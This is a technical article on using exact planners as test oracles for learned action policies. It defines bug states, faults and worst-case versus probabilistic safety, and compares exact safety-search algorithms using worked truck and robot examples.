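# Exact planners as test oracles for learned decision-making policies

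## Background: learned policies, planning models and the problem of judging a failure

Testing a learned policy against an exact planner can show whether a failure was the policy's mistake. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each situation, and a learned policy is usually a trained neural network. A planner is a program that uses a description of the world to work out which courses of action are possible and where they lead. When a car controlled by a policy crashes, a planner can compute whether any other way of driving would have prevented the crash. If so, the policy has a defect that engineers can look for; otherwise, the crash is not evidence against the policy.

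The method grew out of automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions to reach a goal. *Debugging a Policy* (Steinmetz, Fišer et al., 2022) introduced the method's basic principle, that a situation counts as a bug in a policy only if some other policy does better there. *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov et al., 2025) applied this principle to safety in settings where one action can have several outcomes.

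### States, actions and transition models

A state is a complete description, within a given model, of the situation at one moment. In one test problem that Jain and colleagues built, a truck moves along a line of discrete positions. It can speed up or slow down by one unit at a time, and it can pick up and drop packages when it stands still. It must never drive past the end of the line. A state in this problem records the truck's position and speed and the location of each package.

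A transition model gives the set T(s, a) of states that may follow action a in state s. The model is deterministic if this set always has exactly one member, and non-deterministic if it can have several. For example, the truck may lose a package on the way, or an attempt to brake may fail. A probabilistic model, usually a Markov decision process, adds a probability to each outcome. Non-deterministic models leave the probabilities out, so they cannot express that ten brake failures in a row are unlikely. A policy is therefore safe in such a model only if no combination of outcomes, however unlikely, ever leads to a forbidden state.

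A policy π assigns an action π(s) to each state s. A run is the sequence of states and actions produced by starting in some state and repeatedly applying the policy's action to the current state. A policy has one run from each state in a deterministic model, but in the other kinds of model it can have many, some of which end well and some badly.

Models of this sort are short descriptions of very large numbers of states. A state assigns a value to each variable, so thirty yes-or-no variables already give more than a billion states. Jain and colleagues stress that their transition systems are usually too large to build and explore exhaustively, which causes much of the difficulty discussed later.

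### Planners and planning languages

A planner takes a transition model, a starting state and a goal, and searches for actions that lead from the start to the goal. In a deterministic model, it returns a plan, which is a fixed sequence of actions. When outcomes vary, it has to return a policy instead, because the right next action generally depends on what has happened so far. Given enough time and memory, an exact planner finds a solution whenever the model has one and correctly reports when there is none. Reporting that there is no solution is as important for testing as finding one, because it proves that no plan or policy would have worked.

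A learned policy typically does no such search. Training fixes the network's weights, often through reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions in a simulator and receives rewards or penalties. Each decision then takes only one evaluation of the network on the current state, which makes learned policies attractive in surroundings that change quickly. They can also generalise. Steinmetz and colleagues tested ASNets, a type of neural network that learns one policy for a whole family of planning problems, such as stacking blocks. However, training does not guarantee that the policy works in any given state.

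The best-known language for writing planning models is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott and colleagues first developed in 1998 for the International Planning Competition. A PDDL model states for each action what must be true beforehand (its preconditions) and what it changes (its effects). One file describes what a family of problems has in common, and another gives the initial state and goals of a particular problem.

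JANI is a modelling format from quantitative model checking, the automated calculation of probabilities and similar quantities in formal models. A JANI model is a network of communicating automata, which are simple machines with states and transitions. Budde, Dehnert and colleagues proposed the format in *JANI* because incompatible formats and tools hindered practical use. According to *Momba* (Köhl, Klauck and Hermanns, 2021), JANI covers concurrency, probability, real-time behaviour and continuous dynamics.

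The choice of language affects which planning tools can be used. The truck and the other test problems of Jain and colleagues are JANI models, which existing planning heuristics do not support, so the group used a simple estimate of the distance to an unsafe state instead. Schmalz and Jain (2026) continued that work in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*. They still described translation from JANI to PDDL as an open line of research, and gave this as one reason for leaving state-of-the-art planners out of their comparison.

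### The oracle problem

Testing software requires inputs to try and a way of knowing whether the software's behaviour is right. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes a system's correct behaviour from its incorrect behaviour, and they trace the term to William Howden's work of 1978. An oracle is easy to write for a program that squares numbers, but there may be none for a program whose correct output nobody knows in advance. This is the oracle problem. By the time of the survey, researchers had worked on generating inputs automatically for nearly four decades but had paid much less attention to checking the results. A crash is clearly wrong, but without a formal specification, the last resort for judging much other behaviour is a person who reads the output and decides whether it is correct.

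Barr and colleagues compare oracles with an imaginary one that always gives the right answer. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. They write that an oracle cannot in general be both. An exact planner can be both, but only with respect to its transition model, which may differ from the real world. Given enough time and memory, it correctly accepts or rejects any behaviour under that model, which makes it an exact oracle. Any bug that a sufficient oracle reports is real in the model, but the policy may still be wrong when the oracle reports nothing. Jain and colleagues call the approximate procedures behind their own sufficient oracles "sound but incomplete", because those procedures prove that a safe alternative exists. By Barr and colleagues' definitions, which concern the acceptance of correct behaviour, a sufficient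 oracle is complete but unsound.

Machine learning makes the problem worse, since people often train a network because they cannot write down the correct behaviour. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) names machine-learning components as a typical case, and its solution is similar to that of the planning researchers. It tests language models that explain decisions. A model checker computes exactly how good each state and action is, and those results are the oracle for claims such as "this state is unsafe".

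Policies add a further difficulty because they make decisions in sequence. A tester can compare an image classifier's output for each image with a label. But a policy may take hundreds of actions in a run where only the outcome is clearly good or bad, and the environment also affects that outcome.

A tester who checks each decision separately, asking whether a best possible policy might have made it, can miss a failure. In a small counterexample from Steinmetz and colleagues, two states each have an exit to the goal and an action that leads to the other state. Crossing from either state is harmless on its own, because the policy can still exit from the other. But a policy that crosses in both states moves back and forth forever and never reaches the goal, even though every decision passes the check. They therefore judge everything the policy does from a given state onwards, and treat finding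 the particular wrong decision as a separate problem.

### Tests that search for failures

Earlier testers of sequential decision-makers avoided the oracle problem by fixing a failure condition, such as a collision, and looking for circumstances that would cause it. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) calls this falsification. A typical requirement is that two aircraft never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. An adversary controls disturbances in the environment and searches for a sequence of them that leads the system to break the requirement. When failures are rare, most random runs are wasted, so testers usually guide the search by a measure of how close each run came to failing. No expert has to interpret a successful search, because a run that breaks the requirement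 proves that the system can fail.

Adaptive stress testing, one method of this kind, uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary, which controls the environment, to produce likely failures. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method from aircraft collision avoidance to cars. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) examined which failures it finds. Their simulated car approaches a crosswalk while the adversary controls the pedestrian's acceleration and the noise in the car's sensors. They sampled 1,000 action sequences from the trained adversary, kept those that ended in a collision, and found that the car was usually not at fault. In one example, the pedestrian walks into the side of the car as it drives by. In a second experiment, with two cars and two pedestrians, the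 search repeatedly found a scene in which the leading car had stopped well short of the crosswalk and a pedestrian then came too close to the car.

To fix this, the researchers rewarded the adversary only for collisions in which the car had broken a set of formal driving rules known as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. After this change, every collision involved some improper driving, and in most of them the car drove improperly for more than a quarter of the time steps. This is an improvement, but the rules are a hand-made oracle for one domain, and they test whether the driver broke a rule, not whether the crash was avoidable. The researchers say that an action counts as improper only once a collision is imminent. A car that took a corner too fast long before that, and then braked as the rules require, would pass.

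Steinmetz and colleagues argue that failure-seeking tests make sense only where every failure is avoidable by design. Jain and colleagues cite five works from 2015 to 2020 that equate a bug with unsafe behaviour and disregard whether it was avoidable. Avoidability matters to anyone who wants to improve a policy. Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* that a test case that no sequence of actions could pass gives no information about the policy's quality. Keeping such cases out of a test suite takes expert knowledge of the domain. Failure-seeking tests are still right for some purposes. For example, a regulator who wants to know how often a car will be in a collision should count the unavoidable collisions too.

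### How a planner can judge a policy that it could not replace

To show that a failure was avoidable, a tester has to show that some other policy would have avoided it, and finding such a policy is planning. Steinmetz and colleagues observe that deciding whether a state is a bug subsumes optimal planning, while learning a policy makes most sense where planning is infeasible. An exact planner therefore seems useful as a judge only where planning is easy enough that nobody would need to train a network. Enişer (2025), in *Specifying and Fuzzing Machine-Learning Models*, avoids planning altogether, on the grounds that testing would not scale if it required knowledge of optimal policies. The thesis instead compares a policy's behaviour on easier and harder versions of the same state.

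The planner can still be useful, because a test may pose an easier problem than training did. Jain and colleagues consider a policy trained by reinforcement learning to maximise expected reward, with positive rewards at the goal and large penalties in unsafe states. Their test ignores the rewards and probabilities and checks only whether some policy could have been certain to avoid the unsafe states. The goal matters only as a place where a run can safely stop.

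Checking whether the truck can stay on the line takes a few lines of arithmetic, even when planning its deliveries might take a planner days. Efficient delivery requires a good order of stops, and the number of possible orders grows rapidly as packages are added. Staying on the line depends on the truck's speed and position, not on the packages. Suppose the brakes always work, and that in each step the truck first changes its speed by one unit and then moves as many positions as its new speed. At speed 3 it can stop after 2 + 1 = 3 positions. It can therefore still stop with three positions left before the end of the line, but with only two left it is bound to run off, even though it has not done so yet.

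Experiments support this, within limits. Jain and colleagues report that their best methods settled almost all test states in a fraction of a second. They tested puzzles such as sliding tiles, standard control tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, and small transport models, so the results don't show that the methods would be as fast for a real car. Jain and colleagues also call the problem hard in general.

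Steinmetz and colleagues found a similar contrast between an easy and a hard question in one collection of planning domains. In every domain, they could decide perfectly whether a policy's failure to reach the goal was avoidable. In most of the domains, later actions can always undo the effects of earlier ones, so the goal stays reachable and every failure is a bug. For the other three, they wrote special-purpose checks. But deciding exactly whether the policy had found an optimal plan was "completely infeasible" on most of the same problems. This test is as hard as the original task, so testers have to rely on sufficient oracles. Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann (2026), in *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing*, still call the design of such oracles a major challenge.

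Testing also happens offline, so developers can leave a computer running overnight, whereas a car has to choose its next action at once. Steinmetz and colleagues allowed five hours to generate up to 200 test states for a problem and another ten hours to judge them, and they describe the time to a meaningful result as hours rather than seconds. Part of that time went to running the policies, which typically needed at least 0.2 seconds per decision in runs that were often hundreds of steps long. The oracle also has to judge only the states that the tests reached. More time alone would achieve little, since a search that would take a thousand years is impractical even offline, so the oracle is practical mainly because it has an easier question to answer.

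The planner needs no access to the network under test, but it needs a way to determine the effects of actions. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (2025) uses a plain search as the baseline for judging an autonomous agent, and even this search depends on trying sequences of actions and observing the state each one ends in.

Two related approaches to safety also depend on knowing the effects of actions. Formal verification tries to prove that a policy never fails in any run the model allows, whereas testing examines only some runs and can miss failures in the others. Run-time blocking, also called shielding, stops a dangerous action before the system executes it, so the check must finish in the time available for a single decision.

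## Which states are recoverable, and when a failure is the policy's mistake

### Bug states

To find out whether a policy π could have done better from a state s, a tester compares two numbers. V^π(s) measures how well π does when it starts in s, and V∗(s) is the best value that any policy achieves from there. Steinmetz and colleagues call s a bug in π if the two numbers differ, that is, if |V^π(s) − V∗(s)| > 0. The size of the difference shows how much π gives away. What the numbers measure depends on the objective of the test:

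- Lowest cost: V^π(s) is the total cost of the actions that π takes on its way to the goal, or infinity if it never gets there. Smaller is better.
- Reaching the goal at all: V^π(s) is 1 if π reaches the goal from s and 0 if it does not. Larger is better.
- Avoiding failure: V^π(s) is 0 if π never enters a failed state from s, whatever the outcomes of its actions, and 1 otherwise. Smaller is better.

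If even the best policy fails from s, it does no better than π, and s is not a bug state.

The truck on its line shows how the objectives differ. Its state here is a position p and a speed v. As before, it changes speed by at most one in each step and then moves by its new speed. It must not pass position 20, and its goal is to stop exactly there. Every step costs 1, and for now the brakes always work.

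Suppose the truck is at position 10 with speed 4. The best policy keeps that speed for one step and then brakes, so the truck moves 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 positions and stands at 20 after five steps. A timid policy brakes at once, stops at 16 after four steps, and then crawls to the goal at speed 1, taking nine steps in total. The starting state is a bug state for the timid policy under the cost objective, with a difference of 4, but not under the other two objectives. If the policy never left 16, the starting state would also be a bug state for reaching the goal. A policy that never brakes passes position 20 on its third move, so the starting state is a bug state under all three objectives.

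Steinmetz and colleagues regard avoiding failure and reaching the goal as "must-haves", which are worth testing even if training also rewarded short travel times. A learned policy probably won't minimize travel time, so a test that reported every lost second would make the serious bugs hard to find.

### Safe states, the unsafe region and faults

For avoiding failure, the value of a state follows from the values one step later. V^π(s) is 1 if s is a failed state, and 0 if s is a goal state, where the run ends. In any other state it is the largest V^π(s′) among the possible next states s′ in T(s, π(s)), because a single bad outcome is enough to destroy a guarantee. A run that goes on forever without failing counts as 0. V∗(s) is the smallest V^π(s) over all policies. The definitions that Jain and colleagues use for testing are then short:

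- A state s is safe if V∗(s) = 0.
- The unsafe region is the set of all states with V∗(s) = 1.
- A bug state is a safe state from which π can fail, so that V∗(s) = 0 and V^π(s) = 1.
- A fault is a pair (s, π(s)) in which s is safe but at least one state in T(s, π(s)) is in the unsafe region.

The unsafe region includes all failed states but is usually larger. In *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, Cascioli, Jain and colleagues give the example of a car that is going too fast to brake in time, which is unsafe even though it has not yet crashed.

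For the truck, a formula describes the safe states. If it brakes in every step from speed v, it moves (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 positions before it stops. Its stopping point is therefore

D = p + v(v − 1)/2.

If D is at most 20, a policy that always brakes is safe, so the state is safe. If D is above 20, no policy is safe, because no action lowers D. Braking leaves D unchanged, keeping the speed raises it by v, and accelerating raises it by 2v + 1. The truck then either stops at a position beyond 20 or keeps moving by at least one position per step until it has passed 20. A state is therefore safe exactly when p + v(v − 1)/2 ≤ 20.

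At position 10 and speed 5, D is exactly 20. Braking takes the truck to 14, 17, 19 and 20, where it stops. If the policy keeps its speed, the truck arrives at position 15 with speed 5, and D rises to 25. That decision is the fault, although the truck has not crashed yet. Even if it brakes as hard as it can from there, the truck moves to 19 and then to 22, so it crashes on the third move, two moves after the fault. The state at position 15 is no longer a bug state, since V^π and V∗ are both 1. A tester who looked only at the last moments before the crash might well see the policy braking as hard as it could.

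In a deterministic model, a run contains at most one fault, because every action in an unsafe state leads to another unsafe state. If actions can have several outcomes, a state is unsafe when every action has at least one bad outcome, even if the other outcomes are harmless. A run can therefore return to the safe region by luck and leave it again through a second fault. A run with a fault may also end without a failure, because the fault only removes the guarantee of avoiding one.

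Cascioli and colleagues prove that a safe policy has no faults, and that a policy without faults is safe if all initial states are safe. In that case, a failing run starts in the safe region and must leave it at some point, and the decision that leaves it is a fault. If some initial states are unsafe, a policy without faults may still crash, because a run can fail without ever having been in the safe region, and such a run contains no fault.

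### Bug states without a wrong decision

A bug state shows only that the policy goes wrong there or later. Suppose the truck starts at position 0 with speed 5 and the policy never changes its speed. The truck passes positions 5 and 10, and its stopping point moves from 10 to 15 to 20. All three states are bug states, because the policy crashes from each of them and a policy that brakes would not. But keeping the speed at positions 0 and 5 does no harm, as long as the policy brakes at position 10. Jain and colleagues give the example of a car that accelerates towards a wall. The state in which it turned a corner 27 steps earlier is also a bug state, even if the turn was perfect.

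Steinmetz and colleagues reject a definition that may seem simpler, under which a state is a bug only if the action chosen there belongs to no optimal policy. Their counterexample is the two-state cycle described earlier. Both of its states, s₁ and s₂, have the best value for reaching the goal, V∗ = 1, so crossing from one to the other is optimal when each action is judged separately. But a policy that always crosses has value 0.

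This happens because the Bellman equation ties each state's value to the values of the states that follow it. For the policy that always crosses, the equation requires only that V(s₁) = V(s₂). The true values (0, 0) satisfy it, but so do the wrong values (1, 1). Checking single decisions confirms that the values are consistent with each other, but in a cycle consistent values can still be wrong. The same problem arises when a tester minimises cost and some actions have zero cost, or when a tester maximises the probability of reaching the goal. If crossing has a positive cost, the problem disappears in this example, because crossing and then exiting costs more than exiting at once.

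This problem does not arise when the objective is to avoid failure, because a policy that drives in circles through safe states forever fully meets that objective. If no decision leads out of the safe region, no run can reach a failed state, so it is enough to check decisions one at a time. This is why Jain and colleagues could define a fault as a single decision, whereas Steinmetz and colleagues had left open where faults occur for objectives in general. The Bellman equation for safety can still have wrong solutions. In a model without goal states, for instance, it also holds if every state has the value 1. But the correct values are always the smallest solution, so an algorithm can find them.

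### Other meanings of "recoverable"

Safety in this sense is a worst-case property. Schmalz and Jain compare it to a game in which one player picks the actions and an opponent picks the outcomes. A state is safe if the first player can avoid failure whatever outcomes the opponent picks. Other definitions of a recoverable state use different criteria, so a state can be recoverable under one definition but not another.

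*Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues, 2003) distinguishes three kinds of plan for reaching a goal. A weak plan has some chance of reaching the goal, and a strong plan is guaranteed to reach it. A strong cyclic plan uses trial and error, so it may repeat steps, but the goal always remains reachable. In a deterministic model the three kinds are the same, so any plan that reaches the goal shows that the task was solvable.

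Strong cyclic plans depend on fairness, the assumption that if a policy takes the same action in the same state infinitely often, each possible outcome occurs infinitely often. *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* (2019) describes the intuition as a finite amount of bad luck, where every outcome has some unknown probability above zero. If the truck is standing still and fails to pick up a package, it stays in the same state and can try again. Under fairness, it eventually succeeds if it keeps trying.

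Fairness does not rule out a crash when brakes fail. After a failed attempt to brake, the truck keeps moving, so the next attempt takes place in a new state with less road left. Fairness restricts only runs that go on forever, and a crash happens after finitely many steps. Schmalz and Jain make this point in terms of their game, where an opponent trying to cause a failure does not need an endless cycle, so the fairness assumption does not constrain the opponent.

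They also show how to rewrite the model so that a planner that assumes fair outcomes can decide worst-case safety. The rewrite adds an artificial goal as a possible outcome of every action outside the failed states, and it turns the failed states into traps with no way out. A policy that avoids failure gets infinitely many chances to reach the artificial goal, so under fairness it must eventually reach it, while a policy that can enter a trap might never reach it.

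In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) define safety as the ability to return. They consider a robot that learns by exploring, such as a model helicopter, which cannot recover from a crash by itself. A policy is δ-safe if, when somebody recalls the robot at a random time, a second policy can bring it back to its home state with probability at least δ. If the truck can only drive forwards, it can never return to where it started, even though most of the line is safe. Requiring return is in one respect stricter than requiring the avoidance of failure, because any state from which some policy is certain to reach a safe home state without failing is itself safe.

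Moldovan and Abbeel require safety only with some probability, because requiring certainty would rule out too much. They argue that in most environments there is a very small chance that an unlucky sequence of events will break the system. The same objection applies to worst-case safety.

### Brakes that can fail

In some of Jain and colleagues' test problems, an attempt to slow down may fail and leave the truck's speed unchanged. A non-deterministic model does not limit how often this happens, so from any state in which the truck is moving, there is a run in which every attempt fails. In that run, the truck advances at least one position per step and eventually passes 20. No policy can exclude this run, so every moving state is unsafe, even at position 0 and speed 1. The only safe states are those in which the truck is standing still at position 20 or before.

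If a test run starts with the truck moving and ends in a crash without a stop in between, the oracle reports no fault, whether the policy braked from the start or accelerated all the way. If the truck instead starts from a standstill, the oracle reports the decision to set off as a fault.

These verdicts are correct for the model, because safety was impossible to guarantee, but they are of little use to a developer who wants to know how well the policy drives. Cascioli and colleagues give two examples. A person who crosses a road risks being hit by a meteorite, but if the goal is on the other side, it makes little sense to "fix" the decision to cross. And although nobody can guarantee safe driving on an icy road, drivers should still not run red lights. A policy should remain safe wherever possible.

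In one of their test problems, no policy is safe starting from the initial states, because the truck drives one way along an icy line and can slip past packages it needs to collect. In one version, the policy under test still reached the goal in 88% of sampled runs, so a policy can be unsafe in the worst-case sense and still mostly succeed. The oracle also found 23 faults, so some runs must have entered the safe region, presumably by luck, before the policy made a decision that could lead out of it again.

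A reported fault thus keeps a definite meaning even in such a model, but finding no faults means little if most of the states on a run were never safe. A tester should also report how many of the tested states were safe. This hardly mattered in Cascioli and colleagues' experiments, because a safe policy existed in 12 of their 13 problem domains. That result reflects how people build test problems more than how real trucks behave, since real brakes occasionally fail.

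A modeller can get more useful verdicts by assuming that at most k attempts to brake can fail in a run and recording in the state how many failures remain. Each failure at speed v moves the stopping point forward by v, so the worst case is k failures in a row before the truck has slowed down. The state is then safe exactly when D + kv ≤ 20. With k = 1, position 5 at speed 5 is still safe, but position 10 at the same speed is not. A policy that keeps its speed at position 5 therefore commits a fault, one move earlier than with perfect brakes.

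The other remedy is to restore the probabilities. Suppose each attempt to brake fails independently with probability 0.1. At position 10 and speed 5, the truck has no spare distance, so it needs five successful attempts in a row. The probability of that is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, so even the best policy crashes in about 41% of runs. The table compares the verdicts for a truck at speed 5.

| Position | Brakes always work | At most one failure | Any number of failures | Lowest crash probability if each attempt fails 10% of the time |
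|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | safe | safe | unsafe | 1% |
| 5 | safe | safe | unsafe | 8% |
| 10 | safe | unsafe | unsafe | 41% |
| 15 | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | 100% |

The worst-case verdict with unlimited failures is the same in every row, although the truck's prospects range from excellent to hopeless.

### Why a probability bound makes blame harder to assign

The same definition of a bug state applies to probabilities. V^π(s) becomes the probability that π fails from s, and V∗(s) becomes the lowest failure probability that any policy achieves. From position 10, a policy that never brakes is certain to crash, whereas the best policy crashes in 41% of runs, so position 10 is again a bug state for the policy that never brakes.

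We can also assign part of the blame to each decision. The policy raises the lowest achievable crash probability by about 7, 33 and 59 percentage points when it keeps its speed at positions 0, 5 and 10, respectively. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) define incurred risk as the sum of such increases along a run, each weighted by the probability that the run gets that far.

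Identifying which decision was the fault is harder. Cascioli and colleagues suggest fixing a bound B on the probability of failure and calling a decision a fault if it makes staying within B impossible. With a bound of 5%, the truck's fault would be keeping its speed at position 0, and with a bound of 10%, it would be keeping its speed at position 5. This works for the truck because its policy follows a single path up to that point. In general, whether a decision is a fault can depend on more than the current state and action.

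One of Heck and colleagues' examples shows that whether an action is acceptable can depend on earlier decisions. A system makes two decisions in a row, and each time it can take a risky action that fails at once with probability 10%. Afterwards there is a further 10% chance of failure that no policy can avoid. One risky action brings the total probability of failure to 19%, and two bring it to about 27%. If the bound is 20%, the second risky action is acceptable only if the first decision was cautious, even though the state and the action are the same in both cases.

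The verdict can also depend on what the policy would have done in a state it never reached. In another of their examples, chance sends the system to one of two states with equal probability. Each state offers a cautious action that never fails and a risky one that always does, and the policy may fail in at most 50% of runs. It can therefore take the risky action in one state, but if it does so in both, it always fails. As in the two-state cycle, each decision is acceptable alone but the combination is not. Any single run visits only one of the two states, so nobody can tell from that run whether the risky action broke the bound. Even if the policy is known to take the risky action in both states, neither decision can be singled out as the mistake, because changing either one brings the failure rate back to 50%.

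Heck and colleagues use this example to prove a general limit on run-time shields. For every bound strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state model in which no shield can both keep all policies within the bound and leave alone every policy that already respects it. When the bound is zero, a shield can do both by checking whether an action leads only to safe states. In 2012, Moldovan and Abbeel had similarly concluded that safety is a property of policies and that no list of safe states or actions can capture it. In one of their examples, two policies start with the same action in the same state, but one is safe at a level of 0.8 and the other is certain to end in a state from which it cannot return.

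Worst-case safety is a severe standard, but it lets an oracle evaluate each state by itself, store the answer and reuse it on every run that passes through that state. For safety defined by a probability bound, the tools so far cover only part of the task. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) presents an algorithm that decides whether a neural policy keeps its probability of failure below a given bound. The algorithm evaluates the policy as a whole and does not identify which decisions cause it to exceed the bound. Cascioli and colleagues describe extending fault analysis to such bounds as challenging and leave it to future work.

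## Exact search for safe states and its running time

An oracle for worst-case safety has to determine V∗(s), which is 0 if the state s is safe and 1 if it is not. All exact methods apply the same update rule, but they differ greatly in how many states they examine before answering. That number largely determines their running time, which can range from a millisecond to so long that the search never finishes.

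### The min-max update

The rule computes a state's value from the values of the states that may come next:

V(s) ← min over actions a of [ max over s′ in T(s, a) of V(s′) ].

The maximum picks the worst outcome of each action, and the minimum picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Value iteration, the simplest way to apply the rule, first sets V to 1 for failed states and 0 for all others. It then repeatedly updates every state that is neither failed nor a goal, until no value changes.

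Suppose a robot moves around a building and must never fall over. One of its routes is a wet ramp.

| Where the robot is | Action | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| hall | take the ramp | ramp |
| hall | take the corridor | workshop |
| ramp | go down | workshop or fallen |
| workshop | go up | ramp |
| workshop | recharge | bay |
| bay | leave | workshop |

In the first round, the ramp's value rises to 1, because its only action may end in a fall. The hall, the workshop and the bay stay at 0, since each has an action that leads only to states with value 0. The second round changes nothing, so the ramp is unsafe and the other three places are safe.

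The starting values matter because, in a model without goal states such as this one, the Bellman equation also holds if every state has the value 1. Value iteration started from these values would stop at once and report that the robot is doomed everywhere, although the robot can go back and forth between workshop and bay forever. Jain and colleagues prove that values starting at 0 never fall, never exceed the true values, and end up equal to them.

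### Working backwards from the failed states

Most of the updates in value iteration change nothing. Prop-U, which Schmalz and Jain adapted from an algorithm for two-player games, avoids these updates by working backwards from unsafe states. It keeps a list of unsafe states, which at first holds only the failed states. It takes a state off the list and marks every action that can lead to that state as unsafe. If all of a state's actions are marked, that state is also unsafe and joins the list. When the list is empty, every state that was never on it is safe.

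For the robot, the list starts with the fallen state. Only going down the ramp can lead there, and the ramp has no other action, so Prop-U adds the ramp to the list. Two actions lead to the ramp, one from the hall and one from the workshop, and Prop-U marks both. But the robot can still go from the hall to the corridor and from the workshop to the bay, so Prop-U adds neither the hall nor the workshop, and the list is empty.

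Each unsafe state leaves the list only once, so Prop-U looks at each transition at most once. A counter of each state's unmarked actions saves it from going through all of the state's actions whenever it marks one. *Linear Time Algorithm for Weak Parity Games* (2008) uses such counters for the same kind of backward computation in games and sets up a state's counter only when the computation first reaches that state.

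Safe states can also be found by elimination. In *Complexity of Conditional Planning under Partial Observability and Infinite Executions*, Rintanen studies "maintenance goals", which require a system to stay within a set of allowed states forever. The procedure starts with all allowed states and repeatedly removes those in which no action is certain to lead to a remaining state. The states left at the end are the safe ones.

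### Depth-first search with cycle detection

A tester usually wants a verdict on only one state or the few states of one run. Jain and colleagues designed the TarjanSafe algorithm for this purpose. It starts at the state in question and tries to build a safe policy from there. It is named after Robert Tarjan's 1972 algorithm for finding groups of states that can all reach one another.

At each state, TarjanSafe tries the actions in turn and visits their outcomes. One unsafe outcome rules out an action. If every action is ruled out, the search permanently marks the state as unsafe. If an outcome is already on the current search path, it closes a cycle, and the search provisionally treats it as safe. Once all outcomes of an action pass, the search accepts the state and skips its remaining actions.

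Suppose the search starts in the hall and tries the ramp first:

1. From the ramp it visits the workshop, whose first action leads back up to the ramp. The ramp is on the current path, so the workshop passes for now.
2. Back at the ramp, the other outcome of going down is a fall. The ramp has no other action, so the search stores it as unsafe.
3. The hall's second action leads to the workshop, which the search now visits again. Going up is no longer an option. Recharging leads to the bay, from which the robot returns to the workshop. The cycle is closed and contains no unsafe state, so the workshop is safe, and therefore the hall is too.

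The search could not store the workshop as safe after step 1, because that verdict depended on the ramp. The verdict turned out to be correct, but without the bay the workshop would have been unsafe. TarjanSafe therefore stores a state as safe only when the verdict does not depend on any state the search has yet to finish. This rule keeps the answers correct but makes the search visit some states repeatedly.

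### Heuristic search

LRTDP and LAO* are older algorithms for probabilistic planning. Bonet and Geffner state in *Faster Heuristic Search Algorithms for Planning with Uncertainty and Full Feedback* that LAO* and RTDP, the forerunner of LRTDP, can find optimal policies without evaluating the whole state space. The algorithms do so by starting from a known initial state and using an optimistic estimate of the values they have not yet computed.

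Real-time dynamic programming (RTDP) simulates runs. In each state it visits, it applies the update rule and then takes the action that currently looks best. Helmert and Röger's lecture notes, *Planning and Optimization*, list two weaknesses: RTDP has no rule for when to stop, and it keeps updating states whose values are already final. In *Labeled RTDP*, Bonet and Geffner (2003) extended the algorithm to LRTDP, which labels a state once its value has settled, along with the values of all states that the current best policy can reach from it. Later runs end when they reach a labelled state.

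LAO* keeps a graph of the part of the problem it has explored. It picks an unexplored state that the current best policy can reach, adds that state's successors to the graph, updates the values of the states that lead to it, and recomputes the best policy. It stops when the best policy no longer leads to any unexplored state.

Jain and colleagues show that both algorithms can decide safety if all values start at 0. In the robot's building, an LRTDP run may begin by taking the ramp, whose value is still 0. The update there accounts for the fall and raises the value to 1, so later runs take the corridor. But because every unexplored state has an estimate of 0, the values don't guide the search until it finds a failed state.

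### Policy iteration

Policy iteration starts with a complete policy, finds where it is unsafe, changes it there and repeats. Schmalz and Jain's version, iPI (improved policy iteration), builds and checks the policy at the same time. It has a fixed order of preference among each state's actions. In each pass, it explores depth-first from the starting state and enters each state at most once. If it reaches a state it has already entered in that pass, it provisionally accepts that state and turns back. It permanently marks a state as unsafe if every action there has an unsafe outcome.

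One pass may not be enough, as in the robot example. The first pass goes from the hall to the ramp and then to the workshop. It accepts the workshop because going up leads back to the ramp, which it has already entered, and then marks the ramp as unsafe because of the fall. Next it tries the corridor, which leads to the workshop, and accepts the hall because it has already entered the workshop. But the resulting policy takes the corridor to the workshop and then goes up to the ramp, so the policy is unsafe. In the second pass, the mark on the ramp rules out going up, and the workshop's next action leads to the bay. This pass marks no more states, and its policy is safe.

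Schmalz and Jain use a similar example to show that the outer loop is necessary. Each pass either settles the question or marks at least one new state, so there can be no more passes than states. TarjanSafe has no such limit on how often it can repeat its work.

### Best and worst cases

Schmalz and Jain compare the running times in terms of four quantities: n is the number of states; m is the number of actions, counted separately for each state; b is the largest number of outcomes any action has; and k is the size of the smallest safe policy, measured by the number of states it can reach. They also analyse nPI, a simpler form of policy iteration that builds a policy and then checks it.

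| Algorithm | Best case if the starting state is safe | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| TarjanSafe | proportional to k | at least 2^m |
| Prop-U | proportional to the number of failed states | proportional to b·m |
| nPI and iPI | proportional to k | at most proportional to b·m·n |

Any of these algorithms may finish after a step or two if the starting state is unsafe and the algorithm stops as soon as it proves that.

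TarjanSafe and iPI reach their best case when the first action they try in each state belongs to the smallest safe policy. No method can do better, because proving that a policy is safe requires checking every state it can reach. Prop-U, however, has to process all failed states even if the safe policy is to stay in place.

Schmalz and Jain constructed a worst case for TarjanSafe, a graph with d layers of two states each. The only action in the start state may lead to either state of the first layer, and the only action in each of those states may lead to either state of the next layer, and so on. Both states of the last layer lead to a single end state, which leads back to the start. There are no failed states, so every state is safe.

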